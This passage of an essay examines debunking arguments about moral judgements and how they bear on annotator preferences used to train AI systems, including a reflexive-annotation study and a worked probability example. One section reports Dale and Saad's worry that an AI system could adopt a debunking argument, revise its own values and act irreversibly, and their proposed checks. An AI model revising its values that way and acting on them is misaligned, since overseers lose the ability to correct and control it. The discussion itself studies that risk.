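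Realists have replied that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common version. Evolution also influenced people's sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief, which would be much harder to accept. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. A purely causal account of why people believe a theorem would be incomplete if it left out that they understood the proof, and the same may be true of some moral beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Cameron quotes, suggest that the ability to reason helped people to survive, and that once they had it, they could use it in mathematics and ethics. This will persuade only those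 who already think there are independent moral truths for reason to discover, which Street denies.

Social debunking arguments have an advantage over evolutionary ones because researchers can test them by comparing people who grew up with a norm and people who grew up without it. No such comparison is possible for natural selection, which influenced everyone. Hopster (2018) argues in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that even evolutionary arguments depend on the details of how moral judgements evolved. Such details are much easier to find for a norm that exists in only some societies.

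### Which causes distort?

In 2005 Singer used a debunking argument more selectively. He drew on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues, in which areas associated with emotion became more active when participants considered harming someone at close range, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Areas associated with working memory became more active when they considered less personal harms, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. Singer argued that people evolved a strong aversion to killing at close range, and none to throwing switches, because for most of human history they could kill only at close range. He concluded that the aversion is no reason to judge the two acts differently. He still trusted intuitions that he thought had a rational basis, such as that it is bad when a person dies.

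Cameron objects that an intuition can have both an evolutionary history and a rational basis. In 2009, Selim Berker made the more damaging objection that the brain scans and the evolutionary history contribute very little to Singer's argument. Singer needs to assume that killing with one's hands is morally no different from killing with a switch. Anyone who accepts this can dismiss the aversion to killing by hand without knowing where it came from, and anyone who rejects it can say that evolution happened to give people a sound intuition.

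Social debunking arguments need such assumptions too. To discredit the double standard by its history, one has to assume that a husband's wish to be sure of his heirs does not make a woman's promiscuity morally worse than a man's. A traditionalist might deny this. So people cannot check a moral judgement by tracing its source without relying on other moral judgements.

People can often agree that a cause is irrelevant even when they disagree about the judgement it produced. A man may feel that he ought to propose with a diamond ring, but he will probably agree that a mining company's sales have no bearing on how he should propose. If he then learns that De Beers, a diamond mining company, spent decades advertising the custom, he has a reason to doubt his feeling that he would accept himself. This argument fails only against someone who defends the judgement and also thinks its cause is relevant.

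Philosophers have also looked for general rules about which causes to distrust. Harding claims that values which advance democracy have tended to produce less distorted beliefs than other values. Historians could check this for factual beliefs, such as beliefs about women's abilities. But somebody has to decide which moral beliefs are distorted, and a person who already holds democratic values will probably use them to decide. Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that people can vet intuitions by their causes in "nontrivial and noncircular ways". Strong emotion, for example, often leads to error, though Brophy says that emotion can also make an intuition more credible. Knowing that the mothers are angry at the seven annotators doesn't show whether the anger clouds their judgement or is the reason they noticed an unfair assumption.

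### Debunking arguments and AI alignment

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to developers who want an AI system to act on human values. If some of those values have discredited origins, a system that follows them faithfully will act on the errors too. Dale and Saad suggest that developers might exclude people whose preferences come almost entirely from discredited beliefs about in-groups and out-groups, and might include preferences that they had left out because of a prejudice. Coyne's objection to discarding votes would apply to such exclusions if the developer had given annotators authority over the answer.

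Their main concern is that an AI system might encounter a debunking argument, sound or not, and change its own values. Hiding such arguments probably won't work, because a capable system with internet access could find them or work them out. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since it could then lose almost any value. Training it to accept only good ones might teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose developers taught a system to reject speciesism, the view that humans matter more simply because they are human, on the grounds that it comes from tribal loyalty. The system might then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might also notice that people had chosen its own values, often for reasons unrelated to whether those values were correct.

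Human feedback, the method behind most preference data, would not easily solve this. Dale and Saad doubt that adults without special training could adequately judge the system's responses to these arguments, and point out that experts disagree about them too. They recommend training AI systems to ask a human overseer before taking any high-stakes action.

Dale and Saad would rather have a system that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much. A system that ignores a sound debunking argument keeps an existing error, which people may correct later, while one that accepts a bad argument could do something irreversible. They propose an AI parliament, in which several systems with different moral outlooks must largely agree before anything happens. They describe a test that would give three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories to follow and show them invented evidence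 that evolution explains away the badness of early death. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly bigger budget. Dale and Saad report no results from this test. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes whatever theories they are told to follow.

Their caution makes sense for catastrophes, but it lets ordinary prejudice continue while the question is unsettled. A model that has learned to tell mothers to refuse jobs and fathers to take them will keep giving that advice every day if its values are left alone. Developers can reasonably be much quicker to correct such a norm than to let a system revise its own views about killing.

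### Annotators who examine their own position

Annotators could try to trace their judgements themselves. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) drew partly on Harding to test a form of this that they call reflexive annotating. They recruited 30 people aged 19 to 67 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Fourteen were men, 13 women and three non-binary, and 17 described themselves as white and ten as Black. Five also gave hour-long interviews afterwards.

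Participants first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had affected their education, work or relationships. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. After that, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to parts of their identity and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average.

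Different parts of a person's identity seemed to matter for different texts. One Black woman connected her reaction to the job advertisement with her gender and her reaction to the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity. A developer who recorded only her demographic details would not have learned this. Several participants also became more aware of what they might be missing. The same woman wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs.

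The clearest sign of a changed judgement came from another Black woman, who had rated the job advertisement "very fair". On returning to it, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers and wrote that this could exclude people who spoke the language perfectly well. Arzberger and colleagues report other cases in which people's later reflections differed from their first ratings. But participants rated each text only once, before the highlighting, so the study can't show how many would have changed their ratings afterwards or by how much. A developer who trained a model on the ratings alone would have included her "very fair" without her later concern.

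The study also cannot show that thinking about identity caused the changes. No comparison group simply reread the texts, and a second reading might have been enough for participants to notice the requirement about native speakers. The researchers had also filled the texts with cues about fairness, and asking people to link passages to their ethnicity or gender may have suggested that they ought to find discrimination. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that some participants seemed to be performing reflection for the researchers. Others disengaged from reflecting; one man's entire explanation was the word "Women".

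Even sincere participants may have been wrong about what influenced them. People often misreport the reasons for their choices, as the experiments with swapped photographs and with stockings suggest, and they are no better at recognising the effects of their upbringing. One participant wrote about poorer people being unable to afford luxury products but tagged the passage with her gender. Another said that the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A critic might attribute her reaction to an industry that profits from such unhappiness. She described her feeling accurately, but the task did not help her find out what caused it.

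Arzberger and colleagues wanted to record the perspective behind each judgement so that developers could make sense of disagreements, rather than to find and remove errors. The method seems well suited to that aim, but it is expensive for routine use because two ratings took 32 minutes, which cost £4.80 at £9 an hour. Some participants also found it upsetting to recall painful experiences or to admit to having advantages over others. The researchers suggest keeping the method for difficult or high-stakes questions.

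### When outside evidence identifies the influence

Historians and social scientists can sometimes find causes that introspection would not reveal. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that some societies' ideas about women came from the way their ancestors farmed. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so where people used ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women at home, while women did more of the farming where people used hoes. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this in 2013 and found that people whose ancestors had used the plough were more likely to say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, and that the women among them were less likely to have paid work. Attitudes differed in the same direction among immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country.

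This finding fits the debunking argument well. Almost everybody would agree that a medieval farming tool has no bearing on whether a mother with an office job should travel today. The finding also doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own reasons. An annotator descended from plough farmers could reflect on the norm at length and sincerely endorse it without ever thinking of ploughs. But the evidence concerns averages across large groups, so it can't show that ploughs explain this particular annotator's view. Most of the variation in people's attitudes has other causes.

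Such evidence can also help show whether people were too strict with the mother or too lenient with the father, which the swap test leaves open. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators told the mother to refuse the job and 40 of another 100 told the father to refuse. If history shows that a norm has long made people stricter with mothers, there is reason to doubt the answers about the mother rather than those about the father.

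A simple model shows how much to doubt them. Suppose that the norm decides the answer about the mother for a share s of annotators, who always recommend refusal. The rest judge her case on its merits, as everyone does for the father. Then

s = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

so the norm decides the answer for half of the annotators. Suppose also that people who judge on the merits are right 60% of the time. If refusal is the better advice, an annotator recommends it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If refusal is the worse advice, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. These are so close that a vote for refusal is very weak evidence. A vote against refusal is stronger, because only people who judge on the merits ever cast one. Its probability is 0.2 if refusal is better and 0.3 if it is worse.

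Now take the ten annotators who voted seven to three for refusal. Without the norm, and starting from even odds, their votes would make refusal the better advice with a probability of about 84%. With the norm, the odds in favour of refusal are

(0.8 / 0.7)⁷ × (0.2 / 0.3)³ ≈ 0.75

which is a probability of about 43%. The evidence now slightly favours the three who disagreed, although nobody has changed their vote. If the seven had all reflected and sincerely endorsed their answers, the developer would have had no reason to make this correction.

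The result depends on some doubtful assumptions. If the answers about the father are too lenient, s is smaller than a half. If the three who disagreed are the mothers who travelled for work, their votes should be discounted too, because they have a stake in the answer. A developer who looked only for the causes of the majority's view would miss this stake, and could use the same method to discount whichever side they disliked.
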